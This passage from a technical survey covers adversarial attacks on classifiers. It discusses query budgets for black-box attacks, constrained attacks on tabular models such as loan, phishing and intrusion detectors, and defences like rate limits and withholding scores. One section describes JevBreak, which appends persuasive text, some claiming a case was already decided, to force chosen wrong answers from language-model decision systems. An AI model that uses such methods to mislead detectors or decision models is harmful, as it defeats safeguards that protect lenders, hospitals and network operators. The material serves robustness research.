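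Chen, Jordan and Wainwright set B to 100√t. Ten rounds therefore need about 2,250 queries for the directions, plus those for the line searches. They compared the two attacks on ResNet classifiers, and these are the median L2 distances that the untargeted versions reached:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, CIFAR10 | HopSkipJump, CIFAR10 | Boundary Attack, ImageNet | HopSkipJump, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
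| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

A label-only attack has no single query count, because more queries keep reducing the distance between the original input and the altered one. A result is therefore incomplete unless it gives both the number of queries and the distance reached. The targeted version also needs many more queries. On ImageNet, it was still at a distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

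Later methods use fewer queries by measuring less. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at the same distance from the original. If the answer changes in only one direction, that direction is better, and the attacker can tell this without finding exactly where either one meets the boundary. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes RayS, another label-only attack, which replaces gradient estimation with a search over a discrete set of options.

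### Tree models

Attacks on tables need few queries only if the score changes when a column moves by h. With a decision tree, it usually doesn't, because the output changes only at fixed thresholds, called split points.

Suppose the lender switches to a tree that gives a default probability of 0.7 if debt is above 0.25 and 0.3 otherwise. At a debt of 0.3, central differences with h = 0.01 compare 0.7 with 0.7, so the estimated slope is zero. If the tree takes 20 columns as input, an applicant could use all 1,600 queries and end up with the original row. Random forests and boosted trees have many more split points, but their output is also flat between them. NES with a small σ fails for the same reason.

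With h = 0.06, the applicant would compare a score of 0.7 at a debt of 0.36 with 0.3 at a debt of 0.24, and would notice the drop. But the applicant would then be searching for a split point instead of measuring a slope. *FP-ZOO* (Seo and Jeon, 2025) describes two search methods, designed for images, that don't estimate a gradient. SimBA tries directions from a fixed set and uses the returned scores to decide which changes to make, while Square Attack changes randomly placed square patches. A similar search on the lender's tree would succeed with one query if it happened to try a debt of 0.2. On a real model, the number of queries depends on how many columns and split points the search has to try, so the 2d rule no longer predicts it.

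Label-only attacks can also run on trees. Brendel and colleagues note that the Boundary Attack can use any test of success, even one that isn't differentiable. HopSkipJump uses only which side of the boundary a point is on, but its proofs require a smooth underlying score, so they don't apply to trees.

### One-off costs and costs per input

All the counts so far are per input, because the attacker starts again for every row or image. Training a surrogate or finding a universal trigger uses queries only once, and each new input then needs a single query to submit the altered version. If the attacker uses Q queries up front and q queries on each of N inputs, the average is Q/N + q queries per input.

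The table below applies this to the 1,600-query attack, a surrogate trained on 6,400 answers (as in Papernot and colleagues' example), and a reusable text found with 50,000 queries, a number made up for illustration. The three come from different problems, so the table shows only how the query counts spread.

| Method | One-off queries | Queries per input | Average for 10 inputs | Average for 1,000 inputs |
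|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central differences | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Surrogate | 6,400 | 1 | 641 | 7.4 |
| Reusable text | 50,000 | 1 | 5,001 | 51 |

The surrogate needs fewer total queries than central differences from the fifth input onward, and the reusable text does from the 32nd. A tester worried about one forged record should therefore look at the number of queries needed for a single input, while one who expects thousands of altered inputs should look at the average across them.

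These averages are per attempt, and transferred attacks fail more often. Chen, Zhang and colleagues timed both approaches on MNIST digits. Their surrogate took 6.16 minutes to train and then 0.002 seconds per FGSM attack, while ZOO took 1.38 minutes per attack. The surrogate took less total time from the fifth attack on. But it fooled the target on only 40.6% of images, compared with 100% for ZOO, so it took less time per success only from the eleventh attack on. Repeating the same method wouldn't help with the images on which it had failed.

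The two approaches can also be combined. In *An Optimized Black-Box Adversarial Simulator Attack Based on Meta-Learning*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) adapt a pre-trained surrogate to the target's outputs during the attack and send some of the queries to the surrogate instead of the target.

### Query counts for typed decision models

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many calls it takes to force a chosen wrong answer from a typed decision model. The study used 240 records from 16 tasks, including complaint routing and contract clause classification, and treated each wrong answer as a separate target. This gave 990 record-target pairs for each of seven models. The attack could make up to 256 calls per pair, so a record with nine possible answers could use up to 8 × 256 = 2,048 calls.

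The attacker could only append text to one field of the record. A language model wrote the candidate texts, some of which claimed the case had already been decided. The search combined them, used the returned probabilities to keep the best combinations, and repeated the call to confirm each success. The success rate among decisions the models had originally made correctly ranged from 31.6% for Jev 1.14 to 99.4% for GLiNER2.5, a small text classifier. The median successful attack took 17 to 72 calls, depending on the model.

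These counts are far below the 11,550 queries for images, but the tasks are very different. NES starts without information about what will mislead the model and is limited to tiny changes. The candidate texts in *JevBreak* were already plausible attempts at persuasion and could openly state the desired answer. The medians also leave out failed searches, which were about two thirds of the total for Jev 1.14. *JevBreak* reports that no search reached the cap, although it gives the highest count as 251 in the main text and 261 in an appendix. The failed searches had stalled, so another search method might still succeed on those records.

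It is also unclear how much the attack depended on scores, because Birur and colleagues didn't run a label-only search with the same number of calls. They did separate out the cases where the search started without a useful score, meaning that the target's probability was below 0.01 and another answer had at least 0.99. On Jev 1.13, the attack succeeded in 26% of these cases and 62% of the others. On gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, the rates were almost equal, at 88% and 89%. The lower rate on Jev may have another cause, since the model was also most certain of its answer in the cases without a useful score.

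### Defences that limit or blur the answers

The more queries an attack needs, the longer it takes under a rate limit and the more it costs if the service charges for queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, the median label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues would take 25 hours, while the 1,600-query attack on a table would take less than a minute. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a million queries would cost about $2,400 and 1,600 queries would be free.

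A rate limit that stopped the attacks in *JevBreak* would also affect ordinary customers. Birur and colleagues plausibly argue that such small numbers of calls can pass for normal traffic, but they didn't test any rate limit.

Rounding, as in Jev's steps of 0.01, hides small changes in the score but not larger ones. If the lender rounds to two decimals, debts of 0.301 and 0.299 both give a default probability of 0.57, while debts of 0.31 and 0.29 give 0.58 and 0.57. In *JevBreak*, gpt-6-luna's probabilities also had two decimals, but rounding didn't protect it, as the attack succeeded on 88.2% of its pairs. We don't know whether rounding helped protect Jev, because nobody ran the same attack on Jev with unrounded scores.

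The evidence for withholding the scores altogether is stronger. In the tests by Ilyas and colleagues, it raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold, though 90% of the attacks still succeeded. Birur and colleagues also attacked gpt-6-luna through a chat interface that returned no probabilities, so they had to estimate each set of probabilities from nine calls. The success rate fell from 88.2% to 76.5%, and the number of calls per success rose about sevenfold. The chat interface differed in other ways, such as the wording of the prompt, so the missing scores may explain only part of the drop. Withholding scores also disadvantages honest users, who may rely on the probabilities to decide which cases a person should review.

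Randomness in the model's answers is another possible defence. Brendel and colleagues argue that it severely disrupts gradient estimates made from scores. In the loan example with h = 0.01, the two probabilities for income differ by only 0.005, so noise of 0.01 in each answer could reverse the sign of the estimated slope. Brendel and colleagues expect noise to affect label-only attacks less, but they didn't test added randomness in their experiments, which used a defence that masks gradients.

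A provider could also look for repeated, nearly identical queries. Central differences produce many of them, since each pair of queries differs only by 2h in one column. HopSkipJump also produces them when it makes small random moves around a boundary point. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that a system could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud, but they didn't build or test such a detector. It would find fewer similar queries when an attacker uses a universal trigger, because only the original search is repetitive and each later use is a single query on a different input.

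A detector for tables or patient records would also have to avoid false alarms. A loan broker may try several amounts for the same customer, and a hospital may resubmit a patient's record after every visit with only one new code. The image studies provide no error rates for distinguishing this kind of ordinary use from an attack.

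## How must projected gradient descent change for tables?

On an image, PGD can change every pixel slightly and the result is still an image. On a table, the same kind of step can produce a row that could not belong to anyone. Take an invented hospital record in which each column is scaled to run from 0 to 1. This is what a PGD step of 0.05 can do to its columns, taken one at a time:

| Column | Before | After | Problem |
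|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions (0 to 12) | 2 | 2.6 | Not a whole number |
| Ward (one-hot) | [0, 1, 0] | [0.05, 0.95, 0.05] | Not a ward |
| Oxygen saturation (70% to 100%) | 100% | 101.5% | Above the maximum |
| Age (20 to 100) | 71 | 75 | The attacker can't change it |
| Mean stay (0 to 20 days) | 5 | 4 | Doesn't match the patient's 2 admissions and 10 hospital days |

The range limits in ordinary PGD correct only the oxygen saturation. The attacker can correct the age by freezing that column, and the admissions by rounding to a whole number. Rounding helps less with the ward, because it undoes small changes to the ward columns. For example, [0.05, 0.95, 0.05] rounds back to [0, 1, 0]. The mean stay is the hardest to correct, because 4 days is an ordinary value that is wrong only in combination with two other columns.

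In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy sort the rules for a feasible row into four kinds: columns that the attacker can't change, ranges, column types, and relations between columns. For example, one rule in their loan data is that a customer can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

### Repairing a broken relation

With 2 admissions and 10 hospital days, the mean stay is 5 days. Suppose PGD lowers it to 4. A repair step makes the row consistent again by recalculating one column from the other two, and the result depends on which column that is:

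- If the rule is written as mean = days / admissions, repair resets the mean to 5 and undoes the edit.
- If it is written as days = mean × admissions, repair lowers the days to 8. The edit survives, but the attack has now changed two columns.
- If it is written as admissions = days / mean, repair gives 2.5 admissions, which is impossible.

Simonetto and colleagues' repair step always resets the column on the left-hand side of the rule. The attack can therefore succeed with one version of the rule and fail with another, even though all three versions are algebraically the same.

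A hospital's software would probably calculate the mean from the other two columns, so an attacker could reach a mean of 4 only by falsifying the days or the admissions. PGD can miss these changes because the gradient treats every column as a separate input. If the model uses the mean stay but ignores the number of days, the gradient for days is zero, so PGD doesn't change that column. Each time PGD lowers the mean, repair resets it.

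### CPGD: penalties for broken rules

Simonetto and other co-authors introduced constrained PGD (CPGD) in 2022. It subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the loss that PGD raises:

L′ = loss − sum of penalties

A penalty is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A = B | \|A − B\| |
| A ≤ B | max(0, A − B) |
| Both of two rules | The sum of their penalties |
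| Either of two rules | The smaller of their penalties |

In the loan data, the term must be 36 or 60 months, and open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. A row with a term of 48 months, 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of 12 for the term and 2 for the accounts, for a total of 14. The formula adds months to accounts, so a rule on features with large values can outweigh the others unless someone rescales it.

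For the hospital record with a mean of 4, the penalty is |4 − 10/2| = 1. Following its gradient raises the mean and lowers the days, so the next step can change the days even if the model ignores them. This can lead the attack to a feasible row that repair alone would miss. However, gradient steps rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so CPGD also has a repair step.

CPGD was a weak attack. Simonetto and colleagues found that it never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points across four datasets and five types of neural network. The step sizes may be part of the reason. With the ten iterations used in these tests, the published schedule starts at a tenth of the budget and makes each step a tenth the size of the one before. If every gradient is scaled to length 1, the ten steps together cover only about 11% of the budget.

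### CAPGD: adaptive steps

Constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD) keeps the penalties, improves the repair step and adjusts the step size as it goes. In this pseudocode, ε is the budget and N the number of iterations:

```
x[0] = the original row
η = 2ε
x[1] = project( x[0] + η · gradient of L′ at x[0] )
best = x[0] or x[1], whichever has the higher L′

for k = 1 to N − 1:
    z      = project( x[k] + η · gradient of L′ at x[k] )
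    x[k+1] = project( x[k] + 0.75 · (z − x[k])
                           + 0.25 · (x[k] − x[k−1]) )
    x[k+1] = repair( x[k+1] )
    if L′ at x[k+1] is higher than L′ at best:
        best = x[k+1]
    if k is a checkpoint and progress is poor:
        η = η / 2

return best
```

The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget. The term with 0.25 adds momentum. At a checkpoint, progress counts as poor if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′. It also counts as poor if the best L′ has not risen since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved at that last checkpoint. With ten iterations, the first two checkpoints come at iterations 3 and 5.

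Repair comes after projection, so it can push a row back over the budget. A final test therefore accepts a row only if it misleads the model, obeys every rule and stays within the budget.

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD with one component removed at a time. On their intensive-care data, the full attack reduced the accuracy of TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, to 10.2%, compared with 42.3% without the adaptive step size. Removing the repair step made no real difference there, but on the loan data, removing it raised TabNet's accuracy under attack from 6.3% to 30.4%. The loan data has seven non-linear relations, and the paper's example of an equality rule, records per month = records / months, has the same form as the mean stay.

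### MOEVA and CAA: adding a search

MOEVA, from the same 2022 work as CPGD, is a genetic algorithm that uses no gradient. It keeps a pool of altered rows, combines and mutates them, and retains those that do best on three objectives: misleading the model, staying close to the original row and obeying the rules. The attacker needs score access, meaning the model's output probabilities, and must also know the rules.

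In these tests, MOEVA ran for 100 generations of 100 new rows each, or about 10,000 queries per attacked row. That is about six times the 1,600 queries needed to estimate PGD's gradients on a 20-column table. But MOEVA works on tree models, where gradient estimates fail because the models' outputs are flat. On the intensive-care data, it cut the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree model, from 80.4% to 38.0%.

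The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. The two methods succeed on partly different rows. In a comparison that also included an older search attack, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows, and only MOEVA succeeded on 953. CAA as a whole is a white-box attack because its first stage uses gradients.

Simonetto and colleagues ran the attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only rows from the class that an attacker would want to escape: phishing addresses, loans that borrowers failed to repay, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients who died. These are the lowest and highest accuracies on such rows among the five neural networks:

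| Dataset | Columns | Relations | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing) | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 10.9–72.6% | 17.5–58.2% | 8.9–58.0% |
| LCLD (loans) | 28 | 10 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% | 0.8–55.4% | 0.0–53.6% |
| CTU (botnets) | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% | 0.0–95.3% |
| WiDS (intensive care) | 186 | 30 | 72.3–79.7% | 10.2–65.1% | 13.9–68.8% | 5.3–63.8% |

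Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the choice of model. On the intensive-care data, TabNet had the highest accuracy of the five models without an attack, 79.7%, and the lowest under CAA, 5.3%, so a hospital that compared only unattacked accuracies would have picked the least robust model. STG, a network that learns which columns to use, fell from 77.6% to 63.8%.

CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds per model, and MOEVA took 48 to 165 seconds. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA when CAPGD had already succeeded on most rows, as with some of the loan models. On the botnet data, where CAPGD had no success, CAA took 8% to 16% longer than MOEVA alone.

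### CaFA: rules mined from data

All these attacks need someone to write down the rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a three-stage attack, extracts the relations from the training data instead.

The attacker starts by mining denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that must not all hold for any pair of rows. One for the hospital data might be that no two patients have the same number of admissions and days but different mean stays. If the training data contains a patient with 2 admissions, 10 days and a mean of 5, the altered row with a mean of 4 violates this constraint. If no patient there has 2 admissions and 10 days, the altered row passes.

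The next stage is TabPGD, a white-box version of PGD that scales each step to the column's range and rounds whole-number columns. For a categorical column, it adds up the gradients from all steps so far and picks the category with the largest total, so small steps can eventually change the category. An optional extension repeatedly reruns the attack, each time freezing the column that contributed least, so it alters fewer columns.

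Finally, a constraint solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical rules) changes as few columns as it can to make the row obey the mined rules. The solver doesn't check whether the model still misclassifies the row. On a phishing dataset, it raised the share of rows that obeyed the rules from 19.4% to 88.5%, but the share that the model misclassified fell from 99.8% to 78.5%.

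Ben-Tov and colleagues report feasible success rates, meaning the share of test rows that end up both misclassified and in line with the mined rules. These are the rates for an ordinary neural network on three datasets, which cover phishing pages, bank customers and personal incomes:

| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| PGD, then the solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
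| CPGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MOEVA | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| CaFA | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| CaFA with fewer altered columns | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

CaFA has the highest feasible success rate on every dataset, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, PGD and CPGD had an L∞ budget of 100, while CaFA could change a number by at most 1/30 of its column's range. Large changes are more likely to break a rule, so part of CaFA's lead may come from its smaller changes, although Ben-Tov and colleagues say they chose each attack's settings to maximise its feasible success rate. Second, the formula for the rate includes rows that the model misclassified before any attack. On the bank data, these were 11% of the rows, more than MOEVA's entire success rate of 8.8%.

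Mined rules are also imperfect. On the bank data, the chosen set of 5,000 rules rejected 75.1% of the rows the researchers had deliberately made impossible, but also 11.7% of real rows.

To test whether feasible rows correspond to anything real, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried to edit each page's code and address to match the altered row. They evaded their own detector with up to about 55% of the pages. The mined rules didn't help, since the version of CaFA that only kept the number of altered columns low did at least as well. The rules had missed some finer dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page.

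### TabAttackBench: success against subtlety

An altered row can be feasible and still look suspicious to a clerk or a doctor. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, therefore measured how conspicuous attacks on tables are. They tested five white-box attacks on eleven datasets: FGSM, PGD with and without a random start, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The targets were a logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers. The benchmark scores an altered row on four measures:

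- Proximity is the L2 distance from the original row.
- Sparsity is the number or share of columns that changed.
- Deviation is the share of altered rows that are statistical outliers, taking correlations between columns into account.
- Sensitivity is the size of the changes relative to each column's usual spread, so a change to a column that rarely varies counts for more.

FGSM and the two versions of PGD succeeded most consistently but made conspicuous changes. On an income dataset, nearly all their altered rows were outliers, compared with 20% to 46% for DeepFool and 14% to 34% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. DeepFool, which looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary, best balanced success and subtlety. Carlini and Wagner's attack was usually the subtlest, but it often failed to mislead the model.

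Some of this trade-off follows from the settings. The FGSM and PGD attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.3, and any attack that moves ten columns by 0.3 each has an L2 distance of 0.95. The combined score for subtlety is also questionable. Lower scores are meant to indicate subtler attacks, but the score is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on its smallest value. An attack with scores of 0.01, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 would get about 0.04 and count as subtle, despite doing badly on three of the four measures.

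More seriously, the benchmark doesn't check whether the altered rows are feasible. On the datasets with categories, PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns, while most of the other attacks changed almost none when attacking neural networks. He and colleagues suggest that PGD's projection helps it move between categories. The random start is a more likely explanation, because it shifts every 0 and 1 slightly, and about half of those shifts would leave the permitted range and be clipped back to 0 or 1. PGD without the random start didn't change these columns. If this is right, many of the altered rows have fractions in their category columns, like the impossible ward in the hospital record.

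The benchmark does independently support adaptive step sizes. PGD without a random start became less successful against one of the transformers as its budget grew, and on one dataset its success rate fell from 100% to about 40%. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues used more, smaller steps.

### Which distance suits a table?

Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because it is the most established distance and, in their view, suits both numbers and categories. Ben-Tov and colleagues disagree. They limit the largest change to any numeric column, as a share of its range, and separately try to keep the number of altered columns low. Suppose hospital days range from 0 to 100 and the mean stay from 0 to 20, and consider two edits to the hospital record:

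| Edit | Largest change as a share of range | L2 | Columns changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 10 to 8, mean stay 5 to 4 | 0.05 | 0.054 | 2 |
| Ward surgical to medical | Doesn't apply | 1.41 | 1 |

On these columns, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows the shorter stay but forbids the change of ward. CaFA's limit of 1/30, or 0.033, does the opposite. Two studies using these different limits could therefore test the same model on the same patients and have no successful attack in common.

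Both limits also have effects their designers probably didn't intend. CaFA can't change the number of admissions at all, because one admission is 1/12 of that column's range. Counting changed columns treats the shorter stay as two changes, although the attacker falsifies only the days and the hospital's software recalculates the mean.

He and colleagues suggest Gower's distance, which averages the differences over all columns and counts a changed category as 1. This would put numbers and categories on one scale but still treat all columns as equally easy to falsify. Limiting the attacker's costs avoids that problem. If nobody can estimate those costs, a tester can at least report results under more than one distance.

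### Do constraints make models safer?

Adding a rule can only remove rows the attacker could use, so a model's accuracy under the best possible attack either stays the same or rises. The dispute is over how much it rises. Real attacks give only an upper limit on that accuracy, because they may miss feasible rows that would have fooled the model.

Ryan Sheatsley's group concluded in 2021 that constraints make models considerably more robust, after its attacks on phishing detection reached a feasible success rate of only 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with CaFA under the same kind of constraints, and even ordinary PGD reached 67.1% after tuning. They attribute the difference mainly to how CaFA handles different types of columns.

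The botnet results show that a weak attack can make relations look more protective than they are. CAPGD had no effect on VIME, one of the five networks, when all 360 relations were enforced, and accuracy stayed at 95.1%. With only 34 of them enforced, it reduced VIME's accuracy to zero. MOEVA had to satisfy all 360 relations and still reduced accuracy to 40.8% after 100 generations, and to 0.2% when Simonetto and colleagues ran it for 1,000. Feasible adversarial examples therefore existed, but CAPGD couldn't find them. Two of the relations set one sum of columns equal to another, and CAPGD's repair step can't use these because neither side is a single column.

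Two of the other networks kept at least 94% accuracy even when the attacks had to satisfy only those 34 relations, so the remaining relations can't explain their robustness.

Rules can still make attacks harder. On the bank data, CaFA's feasible success rate fell from about 78% with a poor set of mined rules to about 30% with a good one. Some of that drop may be an artefact, since the good set also rejects more than a tenth of real customers. Sheatsley's group used much more lenient rules. On the bank data, rules of that kind caught only 7.9% of the deliberately impossible rows, so CaFA's high success rate under them doesn't show that accurate rules would offer little protection.

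A rule also protects a model only if something enforces it. If the hospital's software recalculates the mean stay, the attacker can't submit a row with 2 admissions, 10 total days and a mean of 4. If the model accepts any numbers it receives, the attacker can submit that row, and a test restricted to feasible rows will overstate the model's robustness.

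## How well do attacks on tables work when the model is hidden?

Attacks that query the hidden table model directly usually succeed more often than attacks developed on a surrogate model, but many of the highest success rates come from tests that allowed rows that could not exist in real data or set no limit on how much a row could change.

### HopSkipJump on an intrusion detector

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks on a model and combines the results into a robustness score. They tested it, using only black-box attacks, on a CatBoost boosted-tree model trained to sort network connections into normal traffic and three other classes. The model used four columns: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection.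 Before the attacks, it classified 99.3% of 1,000 connections correctly.

| Attack | Feasibility rules | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 81.8% |
| HopSkipJump | Applied at the end | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | None | 68.8% |
| Boundary Attack | Applied at the end | 9.4% |
| ZOO | With or without | 0% |
| A2PM | Built into the attack | 89.2% |

Without rules, HopSkipJump wrote values of up to 247,739 into the one-hot columns for the connection state. The version with rules rounds the number of bytes and sets the highest value in each category to 1 and the rest to 0, but only after the attack has finished. The model then classifies many of the rows correctly again. The 42.9% counts only the successes that survive this clean-up, and a search confined to feasible rows might do better.

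A2PM, which swaps whole categories and makes limited changes to numbers, did better and took 0.17 seconds for all 1,000 rows. ZOO failed completely, as attacks that estimate gradients usually do on tree-based models.

A2PM typically swapped one category per row. Changing a connection's protocol or state may make it a different kind of connection, and Silva and colleagues don't report checking whether the correct label stayed the same.

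### AURORA's adjusted scores

AURORA gives less weight to attacks that change rows too much. Its distance D is the Euclidean distance over the scaled numeric columns plus the number of one-hot entries that changed. The threshold is

T = 2C + sum of the absolute medians of the numeric columns

where C is the number of categorical columns. Swapping one category changes two one-hot entries, hence the 2. If x = D − T is the excess distance, AURORA multiplies the success rate by a weight w:

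- w = 1 if D is at most T.
- w = 1 − 0.9x/T if x is above 0 and at most T.
- w = T / (20(x − T/2)) if x is above T.

For HopSkipJump without rules, D was 147.22 and T was 4.03. The weight is then about 0.0014, which reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%.

The aim is sensible, but the formula isn't well justified. The two categorical columns contribute 4 of the threshold's 4.03, so an attack can swap both the protocol and the connection state and still count in full. An attack that changes only the numeric columns can move them by a distance of 4.03, more than 100 times the sum of their medians. Ten more categorical columns would raise the threshold by 20 without making large numeric changes any more plausible. The formula also relies on medians, which measure how high a column's values usually are, although plausibility depends more on how much those values vary.

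AURORA penalizes impossible categories only when the distance D exceeds the threshold T. A hospital record that lists two wards at once differs from the original in a single one-hot entry, so it would not be penalized and would count in full. D is also a median over rows, so realistic and absurd rows get the same weight.

AURORA's final robustness score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the adjusted rate of targeted success, the adjusted rate of changed predictions and the unadjusted relative loss of accuracy. With each percentage taken from whichever attack raised it most, CatBoost scored 13 out of 100 against attacks with rules and 73 against attacks without them. Adjusting the loss of accuracy as well would have raised the 73 to above 99.

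A test that uses unrealistic attacks can make a model look robust while providing almost no information about how it handles realistic ones. Silva and colleagues warn against treating the figure of 73 as a measure of the model. A tester could avoid the problem by discarding infeasible rows and reporting the success rate separately from the size of the change.

### Boundary on the Table

The label-only attack in *Boundary on the Table* uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each column contributed to a prediction. It has four stages:

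1. Rank the columns by their SHAP values.
2. Make larger and larger random changes, mostly to the top-ranked columns, until the label changes.
3. Repeatedly halve the interval between the last correct row and the first incorrect one.
4. Move the altered columns back towards their original values as long as the answer stays wrong.

With at most ten iterations per row, the attack reached targeted success rates of 95.4% to 100% on five datasets. The target models included logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables. The datasets covered credit card approval, forest types, Titanic passengers, balance scales and tic-tac-toe boards.

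These rates are hard to interpret because the results don't include the size of the changes or the total number of queries. One iteration can take several queries, so the iteration counts, mostly between 3 and 10, don't show how many queries the attack used. Computing SHAP values also requires many predictions with different combinations of columns, and the study doesn't count these. If the attacker computes SHAP values from probabilities, the attack also needs access to the model's scores.

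The 100% success rates on the balance scale and tic-tac-toe datasets are also questionable, because changing a row can change its correct answer. The weights and distances on a scale determine which way it tips, and the marks on a board determine who has won, so the model may be right about the altered row. Without fine-tuning, the language model RoBERTa classified only 22.5% of the tic-tac-toe boards correctly before any attack, so the attack had few correct predictions to change.

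The attack respects column types and ranges, but the study lists no relations between columns. The study shows that label-only attacks can run on many kinds of table models, but it does not show that small, feasible changes are enough to fool them.

### Coherent rows, and queries against surrogates

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni et al., 2024) compared attacks that query the target directly with attacks that use surrogate models, on four tree models. One of the three datasets covers intensive-care patients, with death as the outcome. An expert marked 45 of that dataset's 74 columns as editable, and the attacks kept values to valid types and ranges.

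Some columns, such as a patient's diagnosis group or highest invasive blood pressure, depend on others in ways that no exact formula captures. For each of these, Itzhakev and colleagues trained a regression model on real rows to predict the column from the others. When the attack changes a row, it replaces the dependent value with the regression's prediction. This needs no written rules, but it only makes the row typical and doesn't guarantee that it is valid. The regression also treats diagnosis codes as quantities, and the attack inserts its prediction after the step that enforces permitted values, so the result may not be a real code.

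The query attacks were the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. The surrogate was a neural network, and its attacks changed either random columns or those that a separately trained tree model ranked as most important. These are the success rates on the intensive-care data, among patients whom both the target and the surrogate had originally classified correctly:

| Target | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Surrogate, random columns | Surrogate, important columns |
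|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 98.6% | 98.0% | 8.2% | 22.2–40.5% |
| LightGBM | 98.7% | 97.9% | 11.2% | 25.4–32.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.9% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 36.1–48.9% |
| Random forest | 99.2% | 99.2% | 10.0% | 16.1–40.1% |

Information about which columns trees rely on clearly helps a neural surrogate, but its success rates may be slightly too high. Before dividing the data between target and surrogate, the researchers duplicated the records of patients who died, so both models could have trained on the same patients.

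The near-perfect query attacks had no fixed limit on distance from the original row, so they could succeed with rows far from it. On a dataset of Twitter users, they changed about 103 of 115 columns, while the surrogate attacks changed about 7.

On the intensive-care data, the Boundary Attack averaged 900 to 3,500 queries per patient and HopSkipJump about 120,000. HopSkipJump's count mostly reflects its settings, since 50 rounds with 500√t direction queries in round t add up to about 119,500 queries, even when fewer would be enough. A surrogate attack submits one query, but this surrogate had trained on 62,848 rows.

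Itzhakev and colleagues also tested whether the altered rows looked unusual. They compared each altered row only with real rows from the class the model now assigns it to. For example, if an attack makes a dying patient look like a survivor, they compare that row with real survivors. One detector used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a row and then rebuilds it. The detector flags a row if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. It flagged less than 4% of real rows.

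On the intensive-care data, most Boundary Attack rows were flagged as anomalies, but far fewer HopSkipJump rows were. Most surrogate attacks also produced few anomalies, but the autoencoder flagged 60% to 90% of the rows when the attack chose columns at random or by LightGBM's ranking. On other datasets, it flagged rows that had moved only a short L2 distance, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that a row looks normal.

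A further check flagged rows with SHAP values outside the range seen in their assigned class. It flagged 29.0% of the Boundary Attack rows aimed at the gradient boosting model, compared with 8.4% when the range covered both classes. For the other three tree models, the single-class check flagged only 0.1% to 6.0% of the query attacks' rows. Because one class can't have a wider range than both together, this check should also flag more unattacked rows, but Itzhakev and colleagues don't report how many.

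### Attacks on TabPFN and TabICL

A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on many synthetic tables. Given labelled rows as context, it predicts the label of a new row without changing its weights. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, giving them up to 10,000 context rows.

They used three of the datasets from the CAA tests, with the same kinds of rules and an L2 budget of 0.5. The attacker could see the foundation models' weights and context. On trees, CAA consists only of the MOEVA search, so the tree results are black-box. These are the accuracies on unpaid loans, phishing addresses and intensive-care patients who died, before and after CAA:

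| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and much more vulnerable than STG, the most robust of the five neural networks. The random forest did relatively well on loans and phishing but missed half the deaths even without an attack.

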